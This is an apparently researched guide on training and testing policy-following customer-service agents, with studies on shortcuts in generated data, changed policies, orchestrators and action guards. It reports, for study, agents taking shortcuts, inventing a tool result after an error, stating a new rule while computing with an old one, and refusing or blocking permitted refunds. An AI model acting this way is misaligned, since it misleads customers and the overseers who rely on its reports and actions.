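The training method can matter as much as the data. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on generated logic problems. One copy learned from correct written proofs through supervised fine-tuning, the method Airbnb used. The other learned through reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the right final answer. The last three rows of the table show tests that neither copy was trained on.

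| Test | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems from the same generator | 34.4% | 97.3% | 90.3% |
| Logical deduction puzzles from BBH | 84.6% | 35.9% | 93.4% |
| ZebraLogic puzzles | 64.7% | 4.1% | 75.1% |
| Average of eight mathematics and science tests | 49.4% | 24.1% | 55.7% |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the best score on the generator's problems but by far the worst on everything else, so a company that tested only on generated problems would have chosen the wrong model.

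Despite the collapse, the model may still have been able to reason. It scored 9.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because it had learned to write only short proofs. Some of the damage may therefore come from a narrow answering style, which a mixture of training data might prevent.

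The gains from reinforcement learning depended on rewarding correct answers. When Wang and colleagues gave rewards at random, or for using the right answer format, scores on other tests stayed about the same or fell slightly. They also used a theorem prover to check the statements in the trained model's reasoning on problems it had answered correctly. Of these statements, 94.6% followed from the given facts and rules, which is good evidence that the model was mostly applying the rules.

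The gain also depended on the kind of rule in the training problems. With problems of similar depth, training on simple chains of if-then rules raised the average on the eight tests by only 0.5 points. Training on rules that required several conditions at once, the kind most like Airbnb's trees, raised it by 2.0 points. The richest set, which added "not", "or" and "for all", raised it by 8.1 points.

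Other studies also report mixed results. In *LogiNumSynth* (2025), supervised fine-tuning on generated problems that mix logic and arithmetic improved two very small models on several outside tests. Qwen 3-1.7B, for example, gained 10.2 points on the logic test FOLIO. Supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't always damage other skills. *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on a small set of generated proofs outperformed GPT-4o prompted with a few examples, but its accuracy dropped sharply on proofs of unfamiliar depth.

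Reinforcement learning sometimes fails too. In *SynLogic* (2025), training on 35 kinds of generated logic task improved results on other logic tests and on mathematics. But in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025), small models learned to do well on generated questions about what people believe, then did no better than untrained models on a different test of the same skill. The paper attributes this to patterns in the training questions. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) found that models whose training included simple problems could solve harder ones, while models trained without simple problems failed to generalize.

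Training on generated rules can therefore teach larger models skills that work elsewhere, but a high score on the generator's own problems is poor evidence that it has done so. Airbnb's result is stronger evidence because Su and colleagues tested their models on real support cases. But those cases came in the same format as the training data, and they didn't report whether the models got worse at anything else. A company whose tuned model also has to talk to customers should test that ability separately.

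### Possible shortcuts in Airbnb's generator

Su and colleagues didn't publish a test for shortcuts. Their description of the generator suggests that a model could learn several, although nobody has shown that their models learned any.

One shortcut can arise if every wrong branch has at least two false conditions, which is the literal meaning of the paper's description. Suppose each branch has three conditions and a model always ignores one of them. It still checks at least one false condition in every wrong branch, so it rejects the branch and can get every training example right. If only one condition is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, the model misses it a third of the time.

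More generally, if a branch has n conditions, the model ignores j of them and m are false, the chance that the model wrongly accepts the branch is

C(j, m) / C(n, m)

because all the false conditions have to be among the ignored ones.

| Conditions ignored | Wrongly accepted if one is false | Wrongly accepted if two are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 17% |

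In the cancellation policy, a model that ignored emergencies couldn't tell A3 from A4.

If the wording is loose and some wrong branches have only one false condition, training would penalize the model for ignoring a condition, but perhaps only slightly. For example, if a fifth of the wrong branches had a single false condition, a model that ignored one condition in three would wrongly accept about one wrong branch in 15.

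The chain of thought may also reduce the risk, because a model that ignored a condition would sometimes fail to reproduce the reasons for rejecting a branch. How much this helps depends on whether the generated reasoning includes every false condition or only the first, and Su and colleagues don't specify which.

Another possible shortcut is to pick the branch that matches most closely. Some branch always fits in training, so the model never has to decide whether the closest one applies at all. The problems Wang and colleagues used have the same limitation, and they tell the model in the prompt that exactly one of the candidate statements follows.

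The model might also find the right branch without using the customer's facts, because some wrong branches are altered copies of it. If the right branch has four conditions, and each copy keeps two at random and replaces the others with new ones, then the right branch shares two conditions with every copy, but any two copies share only one on average. The branch that shares the most conditions with the others is therefore probably the right one.

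The program also builds the matched branch first. If it numbered the actions in that order without shuffling them, action 1 would always be correct. Su and colleagues don't describe how they ordered the branches, but their tuned models can't have relied only on such a shortcut, because they chose the right action in about 85% of real cases.

### Tests for the data

The company can look for some shortcuts before it trains anything. It can give a simple classifier, such as a small decision tree or a logistic regression, only the surface features of each branch:

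- its position in the rules and its action ID;
- how many conditions it has;
- how many of those conditions also appear in other branches.

The classifier doesn't get the customer's request or facts, so it should do no better than guessing, which would score about 25% with four branches per example. On 2,000 examples it wasn't trained on, chance would rarely move that score by more than two points, so a score of 30% would mean that patterns in the generated examples reveal some of the answers.

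A simple classifier can detect only shortcuts that use the features it receives, alone or in fairly simple combinations. The company should also fine-tune a small language model on the rules alone, with the request and facts removed. If that model beats chance, something in the rules helps predict the answer, even if nobody can name it. A score at chance is reassuring but doesn't rule out shortcuts that use the facts, such as ignoring one condition.

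### Tests for the trained model

The company can test for ignored conditions with pairs of cases that differ in one fact that changes the right action, counting a pair as correct only if the model gets both cases right. If the cases in each pair differ only in whether there is an emergency, a model that ignores emergencies would score 50% on the individual cases but 0% on the pairs. The company should report results separately for each condition, because a model may check dates reliably and still overlook payment methods.

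Cases with no matching branch show whether the model just picks the closest one. The company can take examples the model answers correctly, delete the matching branch and ask again, with an instruction to reply "no rule applies" if nothing fits. If the model still gives an action, the company can count the false conditions in the branch that action came from. If the chosen branches mostly have one false condition, the model is probably picking the closest match rather than choosing at random.

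Shuffling the action IDs and the order of the branches should never change which action the model chooses. Before shuffling the branches, the company has to write out the conditions that "else" implies.

*Logic-RL* (2025) provides a score for memorized answers:

memorization = accuracy on training problems × (1 − consistency)

Consistency is the share of solved problems that the model still solves after a small change that leaves them equally difficult. If a model solves 96% of its training trees and still solves 75% of those after someone changes a fact and updates the answer, its score is 0.96 × (1 − 0.75), or 0.24. A score near zero is good, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts that still work after the change. For example, if every wrong branch in the changed trees still has two false conditions, a model that ignores one condition can still solve them all.

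The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest a harder test, using a second program that generates cases in a different order. Airbnb's program resembles the labels-first method because it starts with the answer. The second program could pick all the branches at random, draw a customer's facts separately, and then work out which branches match. Some cases would have no match and some would have several, and the company could discard these or use them to test whether the model notices a conflict. A model that applies the rules should do about equally well on trees of similar size from both programs.

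### Repairing the generator

If a test finds a shortcut, the company should change the generator and train the model again. Vompa and Tammet made pairs of nearly identical puzzles with opposite answers. When they removed a rule, they usually added another to keep the count similar. This cut the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02 in the rules-first puzzles. With the same number of training examples, direct-answer accuracy on labels-first puzzles rose from 76.9% to 85.1%, though the gain varied widely across three training runs.

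Removing shortcuts can also make a task harder to learn. When Vompa and Tammet added such pairs to the training of their basic model, the accuracy of its direct answers fell from 87.9% to 55.7% on the kind of puzzle it was trained on. It seems to have lost the easy patterns without learning the rules. With written reasoning, accuracy rose from 95.4% to 99.1% on the same puzzles and from 81.1% to 94.5% on labels-first puzzles, although the pairs also doubled the training data. The company should therefore keep the chain of thought when it adds pairs that differ in one condition. The model should check the branches in the order they appear in the rules, so that it works through the conditions before it names an action.

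## Testing on changed and unfamiliar policies

On 1 June the holiday-home company changes the 14-day limit in its cancellation policy to 7 days. Two days later, the guest whose father is in hospital asks to cancel a stay that begins in nine days. Under the old policy, the agent should pass her case to a person (A3), but under the new one she gets a refund of the price minus a fee (A2), and the agent doesn't need to ask about an emergency. An agent that learned the old limit in training may still ask for her letter and transfer her.

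Tests for shortcuts won't reveal this mistake, because they use invented rules, and the model hasn't learned an earlier version of those. The company also needs a series of tests that differ more and more from the training data.

### Five tests, from familiar to unfamiliar

| Test | Example | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New trees from the same generator | Random rules in new combinations | The training hasn't worked even on its own kind of problem |
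| Trees from another generator | A second program picks the branches first and works out the answer afterwards | The model relies on patterns peculiar to the first generator |
| Real policies never used in training | The company's rules on damage deposits | The model can't handle real wording or real conditions |
| A known policy with one threshold changed | 14 days becomes 7 | The model uses the limit it learned, not the one in the prompt |
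| A policy replaced outright | Refunds now depend on the rate the guest paid and on whether someone else books the same nights | The model can't set aside the policy it learned |

For the third test, the company has to hold back whole policies from training. If it trains the model on 500 cancellation cases and tests it on another 100, the test covers a policy the model was already trained on. A generator like Airbnb's should also keep the conditions in the test policies out of the training data.

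The last two tests check whether the model follows the policy it is given or what it learned earlier. They aren't always harder than the third test. A model trained only on random trees has never practised on the 14-day rule, so it may easily handle the change to 7 days and still misread the rules on deposits.

Most cancellation cases have the same answer before and after the change, so the company needs to choose its cases carefully. None of the guests in this table booked within the last 24 hours.

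| Days until check-in | Documented emergency? | Limit of 14 days | Limit of 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | No | A2 | A2 |
| 13 | Yes | A3 | A2 |
| 9 | No | A4 | A2 |
| 7 | Yes | A3 | A2 |
| 6 | Yes | A3 | A3 |
| 6 | No | A4 | A4 |

Only guests who cancel 7 to 13 days ahead get a different answer. If the company tests 300 cases spread evenly between 0 and 59 days, 35 of them fall in that range. An agent that still uses the 14-day limit and makes no other mistakes would score 265 out of 300, or 88%. The same agent would score zero on the 35 changed cases, so the company should report those separately.

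### How many cases to use

If a model gets 85% of 300 cases right, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 300) = 0.04

or about four percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The margin on a difference between two such tests is wider, at about six points, so a fall from 85% on generated trees to 80% on real policies could be chance.

The company can detect smaller changes by running the same guests through both versions of a policy and counting how many answers go from right to wrong.

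The formula also assumes the cases are independent. If all 300 come from three policies, they give little evidence about a fourth, because one confusing clause could affect dozens of cases at once. Ten cases from each of 30 policies would better test whether the model can read an unfamiliar policy.

### Training a policy into the weights

The clearest results on changed policies come from the internalization experiments by Liu and colleagues. They trained models on CC-Gen policies with shallow or deeply nested rules. The prompt contained only an identifier such as #P12301, and the model had to recall the corresponding rules.

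Their basic method was SFT on up to 30,000 complete runs, which included the correct tool calls and written reasoning. Their improved method first puts the model through continued pretraining. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in large amounts of text, and continued pretraining does the same with new text. Liu and colleagues call their version Category-Aware Policy Continued Pretraining (CAP-CPT). It has four steps:

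1. The model sorts the policy's statements into facts, rules of behaviour, simple conditions and complex conditions. "Refunds take five to seven days" is a fact, "get the guest's agreement before sending money" is a rule of behaviour, and the whole A1 to A4 sequence is a complex condition.
2. It writes training text to suit each kind. Every statement gets paraphrases and questions with answers, and rules of behaviour also get examples of an agent following them. For conditions, the model invents cases and works out the result.
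3. The model trains on all this text, predicting the questions as well as the answers.
4. It then goes through SFT on the complete runs, as in the basic method.

The table shows success rates after training with 30,000 runs. Each policy has five tasks, with five values to work out per task. Shallow rules have a depth of one, and deep rules have a depth of three.

| Model | Rules | Untrained, policy in prompt | SFT, no policy in prompt | CAP-CPT and SFT, no policy in prompt |
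|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Shallow | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Deep | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-32B | Shallow | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | Deep | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

SFT was enough for Qwen2.5-32B to learn shallow rules, but it still failed 48% of the time on deep rules. CAP-CPT cut that to 15%. It helped even more when complete runs were scarce. With only 1,000 complete runs, Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.00 on deep rules after SFT alone and 0.36 with CAP-CPT.

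That comparison favours CAP-CPT because the 1,000 runs don't include the text from the pretraining stage. Liu and colleagues generated 5,000 invented cases for each conditional rule, which can add up to 125,000 for a policy of this size. A program or model can produce them cheaply, but a company would also have to pay for the extra training.

Qwen3-32B could already use the policy in its prompt, and training the policy into its weights made it slightly worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can damage what a strong model already does well. Training Qwen3-32B on reasoning it had written itself, rather than reasoning from another source, raised its score on deep rules after CAP-CPT and SFT from 0.47 to 0.58, just above the 0.53 it scored with the policy in its prompt. Every result comes from a single training run, so that small advantage over prompting could be chance.

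The method also risks missing rules in real policies. When Liu and colleagues tried the sorting step on τ-bench's policies, it found all the complex conditions but only 55% of the rules of behaviour and 60% of the facts. If the step misses the rule about getting the guest's agreement, and the company then removes the policy from the prompt, the agent may never come across that rule.

On τ-bench's retail tasks, CAP-CPT and SFT cut the input length by 35% and raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 27.0% to 28.7%. Those percentages match 31 and 33 successes out of 115 tasks, so the model did about as well as before with a shorter prompt.

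### Changing a policy the model has internalized

Liu and colleagues then tested the trained models on changed and unfamiliar policies. In the override test, the prompt gave the policy's identifier and listed only the rules that had changed. In the substitution test, the prompt contained a complete policy that the model had never seen. They also asked the models questions about the original policy, had another model grade the answers, and ran a general test of instruction following.

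The table gives Qwen3-32B's results for the policy with deep rules. The column headings show how many complete runs the model trained on.

| Test | Untrained, policy in prompt | SFT, 30,000 runs | CAP-CPT and SFT, 1,000 runs | CAP-CPT and SFT, 30,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Some rules overridden | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Policy replaced | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
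| Questions about the policy | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| General instructions | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

After SFT alone, the model scored 0.00 on overridden rules at every data size from 1,000 to 30,000 runs. A task counts only if all five values are right, so the model may still have gotten some values right. But the untrained model, with the policy in its prompt, passed the same test 53% of the time.

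The substitution result is more worrying because the prompt included the full text of the new policy. After training, the model almost completely lost its ability to use a policy given in the prompt, although it followed general instructions as well as before. The training prompts contained no policy text, so the model did not practice reading it and may have learned to answer these requests from memory. A company that trains a model to internalize its cancellation policy should therefore check that the model can still apply other policies from the prompt.

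More SFT data made the model better at following the original policy and worse at answering questions about it. With CAP-CPT, its score on policy questions fell from 0.59 after 1,000 runs to 0.13 after 30,000, while its task success rose from 0.16 to 0.47. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that SFT hard-codes solutions to tasks instead of teaching the rules. An agent might apply the 14-day limit correctly but answer wrongly when a guest asks what the limit is.

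Using the CAP-CPT text as ordinary SFT data reversed much of this loss. The model scored 0.61 on policy questions after 30,000 runs, though its success on tasks fell from 0.47 to 0.42.

*Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025) ran a similar override test on models that handle images as well as text. The test either kept each policy's name and changed its conditions, or changed the rules for choosing a tool. The paper's three-stage training method, TriMPI, did better on the changed rules than the other methods tested, so a better training method can reduce the problem.

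These results don't carry over directly to Airbnb's method. Liu and colleagues removed the policy from the prompt, so their models had to store the rules in their weights. Su and colleagues kept the rules in the prompt and changed them from one training example to the next, so a model that ignored them would usually have chosen the wrong action. This training should make it easier for the models to apply a new threshold, but Su and colleagues didn't report a test with an edited policy.

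### Changing instructions that stay in the prompt

Keeping the text in the prompt isn't enough if the text never changes during training. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in a set-up they call OpenAgent. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about places in Beijing, such as the distance between two addresses or the price of a ticket. The prompt described 12 tools in the same words throughout training. They trained one copy with SFT and another with reinforcement learning.

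They then changed the tools and their descriptions and tested both copies on 880 questions. For the first three kinds of change below, they altered three tools one at a time, and the table gives the average.

| Change | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| A synonym replaces the tool's name | 78.5% | 90.3% |
| A random code replaces the tool's name | 65.2% | 86.0% |
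| The description forbids the familiar tool, and a new one does its job | 49.8% | 68.7% |
| The adult ticket discount changes from 0.5 to 0.1 times the price | 68.9% | 92.3% |
| The lookups have to happen in the opposite order | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| The questions and tools move to medical services | 59.2% | 87.8% |

The discount is the closest match to changing 14 days to 7. The model trained with reinforcement learning adapted to it fully, while the SFT model lost 13 points. The SFT model's accuracy must have fallen much more on the affected questions, because only about a third of the questions in the full data set concern prices. If the test set has the same mix and all the extra errors were on price questions, accuracy on them fell by about 39 points.

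In one example, a tool returned a discounted price of 18.8, and the SFT model had to find the original price. It wrote that the discount was now 0.1 and that it was dividing 18.8 by 0.1, but it gave the result as 94 instead of 188. 94 is the result of dividing by 0.2, the discount for children in the training data. An auditor who only checked that the model had quoted the new rule would have missed the error.

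Both models had more trouble when a tool was forbidden. In one version, the familiar adult-price tool now calculated only service fees, and the ticket price came from a tool with a different name. A company creates the same situation when it reuses an old name, for example if action A2 changes from a refund to a voucher.

Reversing the order of the lookups more than halved both models' accuracy. A company can make the same kind of change to a standard operating procedure, for example by requiring the agent to check for a payment dispute before discussing dates instead of afterwards. Reinforcement learning did little to prevent this drop in accuracy, so a company that changes the order of its steps should test the whole procedure again.

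Both models also struggled when a tool they needed stopped working and had no substitute. The SFT model declined to answer in only 0.2% of these cases, compared with 12.2% for the untrained model. In one run, the SFT model responded to an error message by inventing a distance of 10,343.2 metres. Every training question had an answer, so neither model had been trained to decline.

Lv and colleagues repeated some of the tests with a live service that calculates driving distances, and found similar patterns. They tested only one small model from 2024, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

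### Training on changes in advance

Varying the training data can prevent much of this damage. Lv and colleagues altered 30% of their SFT examples by changing tool names and descriptions, inserting unexpected tool responses, and adding cases where the agent should decline.

In the hardest version of the forbidden-tool test, the model trained with ordinary SFT lost half its accuracy. Varying only the names and descriptions cut the loss to 15%, and using all three kinds of change cut it to 4%. The model also declined 99.6% of the questions it couldn't answer. But its training had included the same kind of breakdown, so that figure doesn't measure how it would handle a new kind.

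In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether such practice helps with problems absent from the training data. They used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on reworded requests, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions, but never on tools that fail temporarily. Compared with a model trained on unaltered examples, this model recovered about 27% of the accuracy lost to temporary failures. The benefit is useful but partial, so the company should include the changes it expects in the training data.

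For policies, this means varying the numbers. A generator that always uses a 14-day limit teaches the model that it can ignore the number in the text. The generator should vary the limit across examples, perhaps between 2 and 60 days, and include some pairs of examples that differ only in the limit. It should also reassign the action IDs each time.

### Whether a clarified rule carries over

A company often changes a policy because one case went wrong, and then needs to know whether the new wording also works for similar cases. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, test this with "sister tasks". They started from airline and retail tasks in τ-bench where the written policy and the answer key disagree. They treated the answer key as what the company really wants and wrote a clarification of each policy gap. Then they created three related tasks for each original:

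- a simplified version that contains little besides the disputed rule;
- a version with a different customer;
- a more complex version, for example one in which the customer also asks about something else.

One airline rule lets insured passengers cancel for health or weather reasons, but the answer key also accepts some other reasons. The sister tasks for that rule include a simple request to cancel one insured flight, a similar request from another passenger, and a request that combines a cancellation with an upgrade and a question about compensation.

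PolicyBank is a set of notes that the agent can look up during a conversation. Each note covers one use of a tool and states when it applies, what to check and who is eligible. After each task, a second model reads the conversation and a developer's feedback, then adds or revises notes. The agent's weights don't change. The table gives results for Gemini 3 Pro on the airline tasks.

| Information beyond the written policy | Sister tasks, single attempt | Sister tasks, pass^4 | Original tasks, single attempt |
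|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| Notes based on pass or fail | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Notes based on pass or fail and an explanation | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| A person's clarification of the rule | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

With explanations, the notes closed 82% of the gap between the written policy and the person's clarification on single attempts. They were less reliable over repeated attempts, with a pass^4 of 0.48 compared with 0.87 for the clarification. If a company knows which clause is wrong, it should have someone rewrite it. Automatic notes are more useful when the company knows only that the agent gave the wrong answer.

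The score without notes is near zero partly because Choi and colleagues looked for tasks that current models consistently failed. They also used only 21 airline sister tasks, and each set came immediately after its original. In live service, weeks might pass before a similar case came up.

A clarification can also make a rule too broad. After feedback on the insurance case, PolicyBank broadened its rule and passed the sister tasks, but in another task it then allowed a cancellation it should have refused. It later narrowed the rule to exclude voluntary reasons. That boundary is still unclear, because in one of the sister tasks the agent is supposed to accept "change of plans" as a reason.

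The sister tasks couldn't reveal the mistake because they were all consistent with the broader rule. A company should so add a fourth kind of task, which tests a case just outside the new rule. For example, if the company clarifies that a text message from a hospital counts as a document, one sister task should include a text message from a cousin.

### When to edit the prompt and when to retrain

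For most companies, policies that change should stay in the prompt. The holiday-home company should replace the old limit with the new one rather than add a note about the change, so that the prompt never contains both.

Internalizing a policy makes sense only if the policy is long, its rules rarely change and the request volume is high enough to pay for the training. The company has to retrain and test the model before a new rule takes effect, because a correction in the prompt may not work. Until the new model is ready, the company can send affected requests to an untuned model with the full policy in its prompt.

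A model that is given policies in the prompt shouldn't need retraining when a threshold changes. If it gets the changed cases wrong, the company should first check the policy's wording and try an untuned model on the same cases. Retraining is reasonable if the tuned model makes the same kind of mistake across several policies and the untuned one doesn't. The new training data should vary the details behind those mistakes, such as limits, names or the order of steps.

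### What to retest after a change

After changing the limit to 7 days, the company should test four groups of cases:

1. **Cases near the old and new limits.** These should include guests who cancel 6, 7, 13 and 14 days ahead, with and without a letter.
2. **Cases whose answers should stay the same.** A guest who booked this morning should still get a full refund, and a guest with a letter who cancels five days ahead should still go to a person.
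3. **Cases that involve related clauses.** A shorter limit changes what a guest can gain by moving a stay and then cancelling it.
4. **Sister tasks.** These should include longer conversations and at least one case just outside the new rule.

The company should run each case several times. It should also ask the agent what the limit is, because the agent could choose the right action and still tell guests the wrong number.

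A change can also create a gap in the policy. The guest whose father is in hospital booked on 2 May, when the limit was still 14 days. If the new policy doesn't specify whether it covers existing bookings, the agent could defend either A2 or A3, and the company has to decide which is correct before it can mark her case.

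## Enforcing rules in code and supervising the agent in use

Suppose the holiday-home company decides that anyone who booked before 1 June keeps the old 14-day limit. The guest whose father is in hospital booked on 2 May, so her case should go to a person (A3). The agent must first work out which limit applies, and it may choose the wrong one even if the prompt states the rule clearly. Code that reads the booking date will choose the same limit every time.

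A company can take such decisions away from the model in two ways. An orchestrator guides the model through a procedure one step at a time. A guard lets the model run the conversation but checks each action it proposes, such as a refund, and blocks any that break a rule.

### One step at a time

Balaji and colleagues compared orchestrated and single-prompt agents on a test called JourneyBench, which represents each procedure as a graph. Each node contains the instructions and tools for one step, and the conditions for moving to the next step, which code can test. In the loan procedure, for example, a tool returns a risk level of "acceptable" or "high", and the orchestrator, not the model, uses that value to pick the next step.

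A language model drafted ten of these graphs, and five contact-centre workers reviewed each one. Four passed all five reviewers' checks. Balaji and colleagues used three of them, covering an online shop, loan applications and a telecoms company. A program listed the possible paths through each graph and turned them into 703 test conversations, with GPT-4o playing the customer. In some conversations everything goes well, in others a tool fails, and in the rest the customer leaves out a required detail. When something goes wrong, the agent should make only the tool calls that are still possible.

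Each conversation gets a score from 0 to 1:

score = correct values in the tool calls / expected values, if the agent made exactly the expected calls in the expected order

score = 0 otherwise

An agent that makes all the right calls but gets one of ten values wrong scores 0.9. An agent that skips the risk check scores 0, even if the customer gets the loan. The user journey coverage score is the average of these scores over all conversations.

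| Model | Design | All goes well | Tool fails | Detail missing | Average over the three businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Single prompt | 0.871 | 0.511 | 0.309 | 0.564 |
| GPT-4o | Orchestrator | 0.873 | 0.857 | 0.530 | 0.717 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Single prompt | 0.720 | 0.326 | 0.263 | 0.437 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Orchestrator | 0.718 | 0.816 | 0.414 | 0.649 |

The small model with an orchestrator did better than the large model with a single prompt. The gains came when a tool failed or a needed detail was missing, because agents with a single prompt often carried on anyway.

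GPT-4o-mini with the orchestrator even scored higher when a tool failed than when everything worked, probably because a failure shortens the expected sequence of calls and leaves fewer to get wrong. Every agent still struggled with missing details, which matter most for the guest who hasn't mentioned her letter.

The comparison favours the orchestrator, because it ran on the same graphs that defined the expected calls. At a real company, the graph might leave out a step or put two in the wrong order, and the orchestrator would then repeat that mistake in every conversation. Both models are old, and current ones may handle a failed tool better.

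An orchestrator also can't guarantee that the model enters the right values. Balaji and colleagues describe agents that copied an example value from a tool's description, such as a credit score of 700 when the customer's score was 720. This error happened less often with the orchestrator, which showed the model fewer tools at a time. A company can prevent the error by having code copy known values from one step to the next.

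### Checking each action

Writing guards by hand takes time. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, a system developed at IBM to generate guards from the policy text in four steps.

1. A language model reads the policy and lists the rules that apply to each tool, with the passages that support them.
2. For each rule, it writes examples of requests that comply and requests that don't.
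3. A model turns the examples into tests and writes code for the guard. It revises the code until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts.
4. In use, the guard runs before the tool does. It can read the proposed call, the conversation and the company's records. If the call breaks a rule, the guard blocks it and gives the agent an explanation.

Zwerdling and colleagues tested ToolGuard on 22 of τ-bench's airline tasks, in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. With ToolGuard, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and pass^10 rose from 0.227 to 0.500. Showing the agent the policy again before each action, without blocking anything, raised pass^10 only to 0.273.

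Those tasks couldn't show whether the guards also block permitted actions. Kang and colleagues later ran ToolGuard's published guards on all 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, with GPT 5.4 as the agent. The table gives success on single attempts and includes their own system, PolicyGuide.

| System | All 50 tasks | 24 tasks with a forbidden change | 26 tasks with a permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|
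| No guard | 64.0% | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| ToolGuard | 57.5% | 96.9% | 21.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 77.5% | 97.9% | 58.7% |

ToolGuard prevented most of the remaining forbidden changes, but it also halved the agent's success at making permitted ones. Faulty guard code may explain much of that drop. When Zwerdling and colleagues ran their generated guards on 61 hand-written tests, they passed about 75% on average. Many of the failed tests involved requests that complied with the policy, but the code broke down before it could approve them.

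Hand-written guards can fail too, but success rates rose when *Reason Less, Verify More* used four of them on the same airline tasks. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second experiment with 15 new attempts per task showed almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that result is less certain because it is based on only five attempts per task and was not repeated.

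*Reason Less, Verify More* also compared each blocked action with the answer key. The guard on cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked an action. The guard on baggage was right in only 2 of its 42 blocks, so it mostly stopped agents from doing what the customer was entitled to. Removing it from a larger set of five guards raised the success rate by three points, although a company that looked only at the overall gain from the guards would have kept it.

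Guards work best where the company's tools accept any valid request. They brought no improvement in the retail tasks, where the tools already reject most forbidden changes. In a test on eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% when guards were added. That drop could be chance, but one guard also had a bug that blocked corrected requests.

A guard is especially useful when a customer gives false information. In one airline task, the customer misleads the agent to get a cancellation the policy forbids. The cancellation guard reads the booking record, so the customer's claims don't affect it. Agents with this guard handled the task correctly in all 16 attempts, while those without it did so at most once in 16.

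### Guiding the whole conversation

A guard that checks tool calls can't stop a wrongful refusal. If the holiday-home agent tells the guest she gets no refund without asking about an emergency, it hasn't called a refund tool, so the guard has nothing to check. Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge that their system misses cases where the agent should have acted but didn't.

PolicyGuide is designed to prevent this. A language model drafts a graph of the policy's steps, and people check it against the policy. Each time the customer writes, a verifier finds the first incomplete step in the graph and sends the agent its next instruction. PolicyGuide accepts a fact such as a booking date only if a tool has confirmed it, but it accepts the customer's own statements about her choices and consent.

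For the guest with the letter, the verifier would confirm the booking date and the check-in date, then stop at the emergency step and prompt the agent to ask.

| Part of τ²-bench | pass^4 without guidance | pass^4 with PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Retail | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Telecoms | 0.19 | 0.61 |

The gain was largest in telecoms, where more than half of the policy's requirements depend on the order of steps. In retail, where only one of the 28 requirements does, the difference could be due to chance.

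The graph and the verifier seem to work best together. On 40 telecoms tasks, the unguided agent had a pass^4 of 0.25. The score was 0.33 with the graph in the agent's own prompt, 0.35 with a verifier that had only the policy text, and 0.68 with a verifier that had the graph. Giving an agent a better description of a procedure may do little unless something else tracks its progress.

PolicyGuide also reduced skipped steps. In the same telecoms tasks, 56.2% of guided runs reached the right outcome by the right process, compared with 17.5% of unguided runs. But 52 of the 142 guided runs that reached the right outcome skipped a step or took steps out of order.

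The verifier adds about $0.40 to the cost of a conversation and slows it down. Simulated retail conversations took an average of 194 seconds with PolicyGuide and 35 without it. That delay might be acceptable by email but not on the phone.

PolicyGuide is also less strict than a guard. It blocks the first change that its verifier hasn't authorized, gives the agent new advice, and then lets further attempts through until the customer writes again. Kang and colleagues tested this by forcing the agent to repeat a blocked change in 13 saved conversations, and the repeated change went through every time. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending money, a company should add a guard that blocks every unauthorized attempt.

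### How compiled rules go wrong

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how often automatically extracted rules are unusable. They used a language model to convert the τ²-bench policies into rules for a guard, then checked each rule against the list of available tools. They found structural faults in 29 of the 79 candidate rules for airlines and 7 of the 53 for retail.

One retail rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that look customers up, so the agent could never have identified anyone. Several airline rules required the customer's confirmation for tools that only read or calculate, which would have made the agent ask permission to check a flight's status. Other rules depended on details that the tool doesn't receive.

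Simple code can find and often repair such faults, because they involve only the names of tools and their inputs. But it can't detect when a rule misstates the policy. For example, the telecoms policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying old conversations in which the agent had succeeded. The rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

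The holiday-home company can do the same with its own records before it turns on a new guard. If the guard would have blocked many refunds that staff approved, someone should read those cases to see whether the guard or the staff got them wrong.

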